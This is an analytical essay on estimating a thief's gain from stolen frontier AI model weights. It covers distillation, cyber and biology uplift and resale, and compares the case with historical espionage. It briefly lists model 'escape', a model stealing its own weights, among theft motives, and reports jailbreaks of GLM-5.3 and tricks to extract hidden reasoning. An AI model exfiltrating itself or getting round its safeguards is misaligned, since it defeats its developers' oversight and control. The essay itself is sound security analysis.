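The lag between open-weight and closed models may not disappear soon. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) drew a trend line through one general index and found that open-weight models would catch up on that date. Dborin didn't believe it, because the average lag over 18 tests had stayed flat at just under 5 months. On 3 December, Raschka found a lag of 93 days on a related index. It would be similarly risky to extrapolate from Mozilla's figures. The length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed ones, so they would catch up in about 11 months if both rates held.

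All these estimates start from the day a closed model went on sale. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For an unreleased model, the assessor has to add the months that remained before its release, a number only the developer knows.

### How much can a rival get by distillation?

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes four ways for a rival to train its own model on a better one's outputs. The rival can have the better model write training examples, or trick it into revealing the step-by-step reasoning that its developer hides. The rival can also use the better model to filter out bad training data, or to grade its own model's attempts at difficult tasks.

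The known campaigns produced a great deal of training material. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, and CNAS cites an estimate that these contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. An equal share for each company would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples behind DeepSeek's R1 model. CNAS says each share exceeds the R1 figure "by orders of magnitude", but "about ten times" would be more accurate.

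In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI followed with a joint advisory on Chinese distillation that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and think the Chinese government probably knew. The companies reached American models through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money.

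The agencies say that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but they don't say by how much in their summary. Confusingly, they list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, even though it came out months after R1. It can only have helped with later versions. Their most important claim for a damage assessment is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 went on sale in June and Kimi K3 appeared in July. If the agencies are right, a rival can use a new American model to produce better training data within weeks.

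Nobody outside the companies can properly measure the benefit of distillation. According to CNAS, this would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS's main evidence that distillation works is how much effort competitive firms put into it. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't tell an assessor how much distillation helps.

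Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers a guess that distillation lets a company reach roughly the same broad ability with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less. Small copies lose the most ability: DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a hard science exam, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. Copies can also do well on familiar tests and worse elsewhere.

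Unlike a thief, a rival that distills a model must wait for access to it, and the developer can cut that access off. A thief with the weights can read all the hidden reasoning and ask as many questions as its chips allow. But the thief has to supply those chips, whereas a rival distilling through American services spares its own, as CNAS points out. The middle-sized state could generate 100 billion tokens from the example model in a day, while the criminal group would need about four months.

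### How long would the advantage last?

A stolen model gives the thief an advantage from the day it can rely on the model until the day it could have had something equally good anyway:

Advantage = time from theft to release + time from release to a matching alternative − time to use

If the thief steals a model 3 months before its release, alternatives match it 6 months after release, and the thief needs 1 month to start using it, the advantage lasts 3 + 6 − 1 = 8 months.

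| Theft | Alternative matches the model | Time to use | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months before release | 6 months after release | 1 month | 8 months |
| On release day | 6 months after release | 1 month | 5 months |
| 3 months after release | 6 months after release | 1 month | 2 months |
| 3 months before release | 3 months after release | 1 month | 5 months |
| 3 months before release | 10 months after release | 1 month | 12 months |
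| 3 months before release | On release day, through a paid account | 1 month | 2 months |
| 3 months before release | 6 months after release | 6 months | 3 months |
| 3 months before release | 6 months after release | 12 months | None |
| On release day | 3 months after release | 4 months | None |

A one-month error in any of the three figures changes the estimated advantage by one month, so an assessor should work on the least certain figure, which is usually the time the thief needs to put the weights to use. With the other two figures as in the first row, the leading AI state's 7 to 180 days would give it an advantage of 3 to 9 months. The criminal group and the middle-sized state could gain as much as 8 or 9 months, or nothing.

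The formula leaves out the setup time for the alternative, which is short for an open-weight model because free software usually supports it right away. It also measures only how long the advantage lasts, not its size. The stolen model might be slightly better than the alternative for those 8 months, or it might do things that no other model can. The thief also keeps whatever it obtains in that time, such as a working exploit or a stolen database, after the alternatives catch up.

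The size of the advantage depends on what the thief wants. Banerjee lists seven reasons for a theft: selling access to the model, learning how the developer built it, misusing it, selling the weights to another state, getting a model before its release, publishing it on principle, and escape, in which the model steals its own weights. If the weights are published, everyone can use the model, so the assessor has to add up the gains of everyone whose alternatives were worse. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish, since it would be admitting the theft.

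### Cyberattacks

A few months' lead seems to matter most in hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), specialists had reviewed the network's security and nobody had planted a way in.

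The attacks were cheap. AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the results are a good guide to what a thief could do, though not to what an ordinary customer could. The attack was also easier than a real one because no security team was watching the network and a set-up mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Alert defenders might well catch an intruder in those five hours.

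Nobody has reported a result for an open-weight model on this network, but such a model would probably fail. The open-weight GLM-5.3 scores slightly below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's hacking index, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.5, failed on this network. If open-weight models would also fail, almost all of the stolen model's ability against targets like this one would be new to the thief, at least until open-weight models catch up.

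For other attacks, the free models are already good enough that a criminal has no need to steal model weights. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that the developer of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out what each fix was for and built an attack that could read files and steal passwords from anyone who opened a web page. The attack worked on six recent versions of Firefox.

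Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, but Epoch AI's index also puts GLM-5.3 (160) fairly close to Claude Mythos Preview (165), which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release widely four months earlier.

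The stolen model's advantage is greatest in finding flaws that nobody has fixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a flaw the model found in server software that would let an attacker run commands on the machine. The flaw was still present in the latest version. The model also took over part of a common browser, but the testers had turned off one of the browser's main protections, which a complete attack would also have had to defeat.

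The thief's gain depends partly on how soon it can use the model, because defenders are using the same model to find and fix flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Someone who had stolen the model in that period could have looked for the same flaws before the owners fixed them. Each fix makes the stolen copy less useful, so a thief who needs six months to get it running will find fewer easy targets than one who needs a week.

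### Biological weapons

AISI warns that its estimate of the lag in hacking doesn't apply to other subjects, and there is much less public evidence about how far open-weight models trail in biology. The most useful comparison is still OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. Even after OpenAI had removed the model's refusals, gpt-oss beat DeepSeek R1 by only a few points in biology.

Trials with people usually compare volunteers who have the AI model with volunteers who have only the internet. To measure the thief's gain, an assessor needs to compare the first group with a third, which has the best open-weight model with its refusals removed. That difference could be too small to detect. Suppose 20 per cent of novices complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, 35 per cent with the open-weight model and 40 per cent with the stolen one. About 80 people in each group would usually be enough to show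 that the stolen model helps more than the internet alone, but showing that it helps more than the open-weight model would take nearly 1,500 in each.

The gain would also depend on the thief's expertise. A novice may get clear instructions from either model and still fail for lack of laboratory practice, in which case the theft has changed little. An expert already has the practical skill, and can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so the extra ability of a frontier model is probably more useful to them. The middle-sized state's biologists could therefore gain more from the theft than the criminal group would, even on the same questions.

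A weapons project may take longer than open-weight models need to match the stolen one. If the project takes two years and open-weight models catch up after 8 months, the theft lets the thief finish at most 8 months sooner. This is still serious, but it is different from enabling a weapon that could not otherwise have been built. The reasoning fails if developers of open-weight models start to filter dangerous biology out of their training data. Those models might then never catch up in the biology the project needs, and the thief would keep its advantage indefinitely.

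### AI research

Banerjee thinks the most valuable thing to steal is an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research. If OpenAI had a private model that made its researchers five times as fast, a country that stole it could speed up its own research by as much and might overtake its rivals. Banerjee sees less reason to steal a model that doesn't speed up research.

There is little public evidence that any model is close to this. In April, Epoch AI described the gains to AI companies as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected that to change within a few years. Models have improved a great deal since. Mantell and Stewart describe a more recent test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own research. The best closed models were good at coding and data analysis but weak at designing experiments and interpreting the results, and none reliably met Epoch AI's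 standards. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. So if a stolen model does help with research, free open-weight models may be a poor substitute for it.

The thief's gain depends heavily on how much the stolen model speeds up its research. A thief with an 8-month advantage and a fivefold speed-up does 40 months' worth of research in that time. If an open-weight model would have made its research 1.5 times as fast, it would have done 12 months' worth anyway, so the theft adds 28 months' worth. If the speed-up is 1.2 times with the stolen model and 1.1 times with the open-weight one, the theft adds less than one month's worth.

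A model that makes researchers five times as fast speeds up research by less than that, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run on the chips. Epoch AI notes that experiments take up most of the computing that AI companies pay for. Suppose waiting accounts for half of the time and AI can't shorten it. The speed-up from the stolen model then falls from 5 to 1.7, and the speed-up from the alternative falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so the theft is worth just under 4 months instead of 28. A thief with fewer chips waits longer and gains less. The middle-sized state, which can't train a frontier model at all, would gain almost no research speed.

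Banerjee points out that if the developer trained the model on internal documents, the thief could also ask it about the company's methods. The developer can test for this by questioning its own copy.

### Would it pay to sell a stolen model?

Banerjee argues that a thief couldn't match a large company's prices. This seems right, but a rough calculation suggests that free models are a bigger obstacle to the thief than the developer is.

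If the middle-sized state's 3,000 chips did nothing else, they could process about 460 billion input and output tokens a day. At H100 rental prices, 3,000 chips cost $72 million a year. Judging by AISI's long hacking runs, customers pay about $85 for 100 million tokens with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

| If the state charged as much as | Income per year | Cost of chips per year |
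|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $143 million | $72 million |
| GLM-5.2 | $78 million | $72 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $2 million | $72 million |

The state could in theory make a profit at Anthropic's prices, but it would only just break even at GLM's. Few honest businesses would pay Anthropic's price to an anonymous seller who might read their data or disappear without warning, especially when they have good legal alternatives. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. It also reports that Fireworks, which runs other developers' models for paying customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, nearly 90 times what the state could process.

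Banerjee makes one exception, for an unreleased model that is better value than anything on sale. The developer could respond by releasing it and undercutting the thief. Selling the model publicly would also expose the theft, because a developer can train a model to react to a secret passphrase and then try the phrase on the suspicious service.

Criminals are more likely customers, since they would pay for a model without filters and can't complain to the police. But the seller would have to compete with GLM-5.3 and with people who resell access to hijacked accounts and pay nothing for the computing.

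A thief needs no chips to sell the weights. Banerjee mentions states that might pay $100 million or more, but doubts that the weights are worth that price if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. A buyer would also start later than the thief. If the sale takes three months to arrange, an 8-month advantage shrinks to 5 by the time the buyer gets the weights. A seller therefore has reason to sell quickly, and the developer should assume that any sale will happen early.

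### Are stolen weights worth little or a great deal?

Some people think stolen weights are nearly worthless if the developer had only a short lead over the thief, while others think the theft of the right model could decide which country leads in AI. Banerjee holds both views, but about different models.

An assessor who concludes that the weights are worth little has to assume that the model is on sale or soon will be, and that a lag measured on general tests also applies to the thief's purpose. The second assumption looks wrong for hacking, where the lag is about twice as long. The assessor also has to assume that nothing the thief does in the meantime has lasting effects, and that companies will keep publishing strong models. This last assumption is uncertain. ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models,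 and Epoch AI notes that Alibaba and Meta have both wavered over publishing theirs.

The stolen weights would be worth a great deal for AI research only if the private model is well ahead of anything public and speeds up research several times over, even after counting the wait for experiments. The thief would also need the chips and researchers to exploit the model, and would have to get it working before the lead runs out. Only the leading AI state could meet those requirements, and the published evidence doesn't show that any model yet has both the necessary lead and the necessary effect on research speed. But the developer would know better than the public, since it can measure how much faster its own researchers work with the model.

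Developers could increase what a thief would gain by keeping their best models private. Rivals can't distil a model they can't access, so their alternatives would improve more slowly and lag further behind, making the stolen weights more valuable.

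## How does this compare with earlier espionage losses?

Stolen weights resemble a stolen hacking tool more than a stolen weapon design, because the thief can use them without learning to build anything. But the people who assessed past thefts of weapon designs faced the same hard question of how much the thief gained beyond what it could have developed on its own. In 1999, after a long argument about Chinese nuclear espionage, American intelligence agencies concluded that they couldn't answer it.

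### The 1999 assessment of China's nuclear espionage

In 1995 a Chinese national walked into an American office in Asia with an armful of secret Chinese documents. One, dated 1988, listed the characteristics of several American nuclear warheads. According to Cirincione (1999), in *Cox Report and the Threat from China*, much of this was already public, but the radius of the first explosive stage of the W88, the most advanced small American warhead, was not. Officials suspected a leak from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory between 1984 and 1988, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

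The first firm evidence of the loss came from the thief's side, and someone may have planted it. The Congressional Research Service lists several possible motives for doing so, including making China's arsenal look more formidable and provoking a disruptive spy hunt in the United States.

In February 1999 the Director of Central Intelligence, George Tenet, put Robert Walpole, the senior intelligence officer for nuclear weapons, in charge of a damage assessment. CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) describes a team from the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, along with weapons designers from the three nuclear laboratories. The team had few records of what was missing, so it studied China's whole weapons programme and looked for places where American information had played a role. It finished in about two months.

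A panel of outside experts led by David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, then read the assessment, questioned the team and agreed with its conclusions. Some people had called for an outside review because they suspected the government would play down the damage to protect its relations with China.

Walpole told the team to separate what they knew, what they didn't know, what they couldn't know, what they judged from evidence and what they speculated from experience. The U.S. Intelligence Community's public version, *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*, doesn't label its findings this way, but most fit one of these categories. The same categories would work for assessing the damage from the theft of the example model.

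| Category | From the 1999 findings | For stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Known | China had basic design information on several modern re-entry vehicles, including the W88's | The thief copied the finished model |
| Not known | Whether China had blueprints | Whether the thief also took the serving software |
| Unknowable | How much of China's progress came from spying | How much the thief's next model will owe to the stolen one |
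| Judged from evidence | China probably used the information to improve its own designs, not to copy American ones | The thief has about 3,000 chips |
| Speculation | China might now be more willing to share its older technology | The thief might sell the weights once it has something better |

(A re-entry vehicle is the shell that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere.)

Investigators can plan better if they separate what is not yet known from what can't be known. More work might show whether the thief took the serving software, but it won't show exactly how much of a future model was derived from a stolen one. The assessor should say so early and spend the time on something else.

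The assessment's main finding was that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's development of future weapons by helping it concentrate on promising designs and avoid poor ones. The assessment did not estimate how many months or years China had saved. China had also learned from conferences, press leaks, declassified documents and its own research, and the relative contribution of each "cannot be determined". The Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds China Pilfered U.S. Nuclear Secrets* quoted a senior official as saying, "We can't determine how much they got".

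China had not visibly modernised its deployed missile force or fielded a new nuclear weapon. For years it had been able to put several warheads on its largest missile, but had not done so. This was fairly strong evidence that the theft had done little harm so far, because missiles and nuclear tests are hard to hide. A similar lack of visible change after a theft of model weights would be much weaker evidence, because a state could run thousands of copies of the model in an ordinary data centre that would look the same in satellite photographs.

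### The Cox Committee's darker account

A month later, a committee of the House of Representatives led by Christopher Cox published a far more alarming report. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*, the committee found that China had stolen information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles. The committee claimed that China now had design information "on a par with our own", and that it could have more than 1,000 warheads on long-range missiles by 2015 if it aggressively developed missiles that carry several warheads each.

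In 2015, the Federation of American Scientists estimated China's entire stockpile at about 260 warheads. This doesn't quite prove the committee wrong, because it had only described what China could do. But a reader in 1999 could easily have taken the committee's larger number for a forecast.

The figure of seven warheads also combined unequal losses. John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, said the intelligence agencies' best estimate was that China had design information on two warheads, the W70 and the W88. On four others it had only classified facts such as the ratio of explosive power to weight. An assessor of stolen AI models could make the same mistake by announcing that ten models were "compromised" when the thief had the weights of two and only the test scores of the other eight.

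Spratt, a member of the committee, complained that it had relied on a few witnesses and hadn't checked their claims with experts at the laboratories. The committee heard testimony about the nuclear secrets on only two days. Cirincione, who had spent nine years on the staff of House committees, called the report a propaganda piece and quoted Norman Dicks, another member of the committee, who had described it as a "worst case assessment".

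The two accounts overlapped more than the public argument suggested. Both found that China had information on more than one warhead, and neither found that China had deployed a weapon based on that information. The committee admitted that the effect on China's programme was hard to assess "because so much is unknown". Much of the disagreement was about timing, with the intelligence agencies emphasising what China had done with the information and the committee emphasising what China might do next.

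In June 1999, a presidential advisory board endorsed Walpole's assessment. Some people thought China had learned very little, and others thought it had nearly duplicated the W88, but the board decided that "none of these extreme views holds water."

Outsiders could not settle how much stolen information had helped China. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, argued that nobody could separate its benefit from that of public knowledge and China's own work. A former lawyer for the committee replied that its important findings rested almost entirely on classified evidence. Danny Stillman, who had worked at Los Alamos, reported that Chinese weapons scientists he had met said they had begun research on small warheads in the 1970s but were held back until 1992 by a lack of supercomputers. The scientists had an obvious reason to deny using stolen secrets, but if their account was true, the most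 useful thing China lacked was computing power.

### How large was the damage from Snowden's leaks?

Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents in 2013. Two parts of the American government then assessed the damage quite differently.

The Defense Department reviewed all of the more than 1.5 million documents it thought Snowden had removed. The House Intelligence Committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) says it did this "out of an abundance of caution". The committee's full review, much of it still secret, adds that the aim was to find the maximum possible damage. The intelligence agencies sorted the documents into three groups and assessed only the first. A June 2014 column in the Lawrence Journal-World, *Snowden's impact being reassessed*, gives the approximate numbers.

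| Group | Documents | Did the intelligence agencies assess them? |
|---|---|---|
| Published by the media | 300 | Yes, and the work was still going on in 2016 |
| Probably in journalists' hands but unpublished | 200,000 | No |
| Probably downloaded, whereabouts unknown | 1.5 million | No |

The House Intelligence Committee thought the agencies' assessment was far too narrow. Published documents made up less than 0.1 per cent of the total, and the agencies had no plans to assess the rest. The assessment also lacked the recommendations for better security that Directive 732 requires. The committee concluded that the full damage was unknown, but was confident that it was "tremendous".

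Critics thought the Defense Department had made the opposite mistake. Defense Intelligence Agency (2013), the department's first assessment of the Snowden leak, called the scope of the compromised knowledge "staggering". But the government released only 12 of its 39 pages and blacked out the whole section on impact, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon report calls Snowden leak 'staggering' but lacks specifics*.

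*The Pentagon report on Snowden's 'grave' threat is gravely overblown* (Sanchez, 2014) mainly objects that officials and politicians presented a study of possible harm as proof of actual harm. The assessment covered military documents that Snowden might have copied. It left out NSA material, which made up nearly everything newspapers had published. Sanchez adds that officials seemed to assume Snowden had taken every document he had access to, while Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who received the files, spoke of tens of thousands.

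Sanchez also found the word "grave" circular. A document is classified top secret if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage", so any theft of top-secret documents counts as grave, whatever they contain. An assessment of stolen AI weights could be circular in the same way. If a developer has already rated a model "High" for biological risk, repeating that rating after a theft gives the government no information about the thief's chips, skills or alternatives.

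The number of documents Edward Snowden took was disputed. emptywheel's *One Fifth of Documents Edward Snowden Stole Were Blank* (2017) points out that officials reached 1.5 million by subtracting some 374,000 blank documents from the total, and that Congress had reason to want a big number because it was trying to give the Defense Department money to repair the damage. VICE News' *Inside Washington's Quest to Bring Down Edward Snowden* describes members of both parties pressing officials for parts of the damage assessment that they could make public.

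Officials later lowered their early estimates of how much Snowden had taken. In June 2014 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, said "it doesn't look like he took as much" as they had first thought. They had feared that Snowden had compromised the networks the military uses to command its forces. Clapper still called the damage profound. Rosenzweig (2014), in *How Much Harm Did Snowden Do?*, doubted that outsiders could judge the harm fairly, and suspected that insiders might struggle too, for the opposite reasons.

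A military planner deciding which codes to change needs a worst-case estimate, while a legislator asking how much harm a leak has done needs an estimate of the harm that actually occurred. Quoting the worst-case figure to the legislator would be misleading. After a theft of weights, the assessor should keep separate counts of the models the intruder could have read, the models it probably copied and the models it is known to have run.

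It is easier to work out how much was taken with weights than with documents, because the files are so large. Suppose an intruder could read twenty models, each as large as the example model, and 2 terabytes left the network. If the intruder compressed each model to 290 gigabytes, those 2 terabytes could have held at most six. Counting all twenty as stolen would overstate the loss more than threefold, unless somebody also carried copies out on a drive.

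Some of the damage from Snowden's leaks didn't depend on whether an enemy read the files. The House committee estimated that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars repairing the damage and would eventually spend billions. Anyone who suspects a loss may have to pay for precautions before learning whether they were necessary.

### How much time did spying save the Soviet bomb project?

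Espionage probably saved the Soviet atomic bomb project between one and three years. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, says historians credit espionage with saving one to two years. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet project, judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* that without spying the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. The first Soviet test was on 29 August 1949, so his estimate implies a saving of 16 to 40 months.

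Spies gave the Soviet bomb program a great deal of help. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, sent Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway explains that the Soviet designers chose to copy that bomb because they were under pressure to work fast. They also learned from the spies that plutonium tends to start splitting by itself, which ruled out the simplest kind of bomb. They couldn't have discovered this themselves at the time because they had no plutonium.

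The Soviets still took 50 months to get from Fuchs's description to a test. Mistrust caused part of the delay. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible had reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it for almost a year, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap and partly because the German army was approaching Moscow.

Secrecy also slowed the work. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, could not tell most colleagues that the information was stolen. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he passed it on by proposing promising lines of research and suggesting ideas at seminars, and the physicists then did the research themselves. Many of them thought Kurchatov had remarkable intuition. The physicist Rudolf Peierls recounted in The New York Review of Books that even those who saw Fuchs's description had to check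 everything because they couldn't be sure it was reliable.

In the comments on his blog post *Why spy?*, the historian Wellerstein (2015) notes that the Soviet scientists redid all of the work independently, which makes it hard to estimate how much time and effort the stolen secrets saved them.

Stolen information could also mislead the thief. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and one Soviet team worked from them. Igor Tamm's group, which included Andrei Sakharov, checked that team's design and concluded that it wouldn't work. Sakharov, who hadn't seen the stolen material, came up with a different design, which the Soviet Union tested in 1953. A thief of model weights is much less likely to waste years this way, because it can ask the model a few hundred questions with known answers and find out the same afternoon whether the copy works.

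The Soviet Union's largest obstacle was getting material rather than knowledge. Wellerstein points out that most of the work of making a nuclear weapon is making the plutonium or enriched uranium, and the Soviet Union had to work out most of that for itself. In August 1945 it didn't know where its uranium would come from. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. In May 1945 Soviet scientists had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that the find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. If he was right, it may have saved nearly as much time as the espionage did.

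Almost all the American officials who tried to predict when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb guessed too late. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most likely. Gordin observes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that none of the well-known forecasts explicitly allowed for espionage. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, knew more about Soviet spying than the other forecasters but apparently ignored it. Someone assessing the damage from stolen model weights at least starts out knowing that a theft occurred.

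Groves's other mistake would be easier to repeat. He correctly saw that shortages of uranium and industry would hold the Soviet Union back, and he knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. But uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it, and Stalin was willing to sacrifice the rest of the economy to get it. An assessor who counts a state's AI chips and assumes it will keep using most of them for ordinary purposes could make the same mistake. The middle-sized state might hand all 3,000 of its chips to its intelligence service in a week if it wanted the model badly enough.

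Gordin also noticed that in 1945, 1947 and 1949 people kept predicting a bomb in "five years", but meant different things by having one. Some may have meant a working reactor, others a first test or a usable stockpile. "The thief can use the model" is just as vague unless the assessor says whether it means running a single slow copy in a laboratory or thousands of agents every day.

### EternalBlue: from publication to global damage in four weeks

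Stolen software can be useful almost immediately. On 14 April 2017, an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of hacking tools that experts traced to the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer without the owner clicking on anything.

On 12 May, 28 days later, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread by itself from computer to computer, locking the owners' files and displaying a demand for payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June a second program, NotPetya, which they blamed on Russia, used the same tool and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate.

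Neither attacker needed the NSA's expertise. The Shadow Brokers had published a finished program that ran on an ordinary computer. WannaCry's creators had to attach it to file-locking software, which criminals had been writing for years.

The 28 days are counted from publication, not from the theft, so they don't show how long the first user took to use the tools. The Shadow Brokers began advertising stolen NSA tools in August 2016, and the security company Symantec later reported that a Chinese group had been using some related NSA tools since March 2016. Nobody outside the agencies involved seems to know when the tools were first stolen or copied.

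Microsoft was also able to patch the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. It released the patch in March 2017, a month before the tool became public, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and WannaCry mostly hit machines whose owners hadn't installed it. A security researcher also slowed the attack on its first day by registering a web address that the program checked before locking any files. A developer can't disable stolen weights with an update. The nearest equivalent is to fix the software that the model might attack, which removes only one of the model's uses.

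### Why is it slow to copy an advanced weapon?

Software can spread in four weeks, but by 1999 China had fielded nothing based on warhead data that leaked in the 1980s. Two well-known studies offer an explanation.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by doing something and can't fully write down, such as knowing when to distrust a computer simulation. The designers had learned much of their judgement by working for years beside more experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill could die out, and people would partly have to invent the weapons again.

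Like those future designers, a thief has the documents but not the colleagues. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and took more than five years to test one, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war.

The Soviet bomb project gives only limited support to the argument that stolen documents are of little help without experience. It took about as long as the American project despite the stolen design, but Holloway's account suggests that a shortage of uranium caused much of the delay. An expert American team that moved to Moscow in 1945 would have had to wait for uranium too.

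*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that imitation has become harder because weapons have become more complex. A military aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, while a recent one has about 300,000. Before the First World War, Germany took only a few years to match Britain's new type of battleship, the dreadnought, because its existing shipyards and steelworks could handle most of the production. China has struggled much longer to match the American F-22 fighter, especially its engines, even though it could study stolen files and had many more ways to obtain foreign technology than Germany had. According to Gilli and Gilli, the knowledge China lacks is held by large organisations that have spent decades making and testing such machines.

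James Mulvenon, a military analyst whom Cirincione quotes, made the point more briefly in 1999: "It is only half the battle to steal technology."

One weakness of this reasoning is that a copy need not equal the original to be dangerous. A fighter with a worse engine can still shoot down an airliner or threaten a neighbour, and a crude atomic bomb can still destroy a city. The limits of imitation are therefore a better guide to how soon the thief will match the victim than to how soon it will be able to do serious harm.

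### Does the argument hold for weights?

For running the model, mostly not. For building the next one, it does.

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and the Soviet government kept them. Soviet pilots could learn to fly them fairly soon, but engineers had to take one apart and copy it piece by piece, and the Soviet version didn't fly until May 1947. Stolen weights are something like the captured bomber, except that the thief can make another perfect copy in the time it takes to duplicate a file. The thief has to work out how to build a model only if it wants a better one.

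Weights also carry a kind of tacit knowledge. A developer can't write down how its model finds a flaw in a program any more than a weapons designer can write down good judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument rests on the fact that human skill has to pass slowly from one person to another, but a model's skill is stored in its weights, so a thief who copies the weights gets the skill as well.

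Gilli and Gilli's argument fails for a related reason: a file of weights is the finished product, not a description of one.

Some of the developer's tacit knowledge isn't stolen with the weights, so the thief's engineers and users still have a lot to learn. But they are learning to use a working model, so the delay is closer to the time needed to learn to fly a bomber than to the time needed to build a factory for it.

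A thief who steals model weights still needs chips to run them, much as the Soviet Union still needed uranium after stealing nuclear secrets. Both materials are scarce and controlled by a few countries, but the need for chips is a weaker obstacle. Even a small thief can rent enough chips by the hour to run the example model, which was impossible with plutonium in 1945. A thief who can't stockpile chips can also start with whatever it has, because even one copy of the model is useful, while a bomb can't be built with half the plutonium it needs.

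The limits of imitation apply much more to a thief that wants to become a leading developer, because the weights don't contain most of the victim's know-how. A thief that expects to build the stolen model's successor may well struggle, as China did in trying to match the F-22.

Delay also reduces the value of stolen weights more than it reduced the value of stolen nuclear secrets. The Soviet Union needed four years, until 1949, to build a bomb using Fuchs's description, and the bomb was still worth having for decades. If a thief needs four years to run a stolen model, free models will have overtaken it long before then. An assessor can therefore treat a weight thief's slow progress as good news, provided that it really is slow, although the same conclusion would have been a mistake for the bomb.

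### The cases side by side

The times in this comparison have different starting points, because for some of the losses nobody knows the date of the theft.

| Case | Form of the loss | What else the thief needed | Time to use | Could outsiders see the use? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead data, China | Design details and concepts; blueprints uncertain | Designers, nuclear material, tests | No new weapon deployed by 1999, at least 11 years after the suspected leak | Usually, since tests and missiles are hard to hide | Better security, but no way to take the information back |
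| Snowden's files | Documents | Readers who understood them | Potentially the same day | Yes for newspapers, rarely for a foreign spy service | Change the exposed methods, at a cost of billions |
| Soviet atomic bomb | A detailed description of a working bomb | Uranium, reactors and over 600,000 people | 50 months from Fuchs's description | Yes, the United States announced the test within a month | None |
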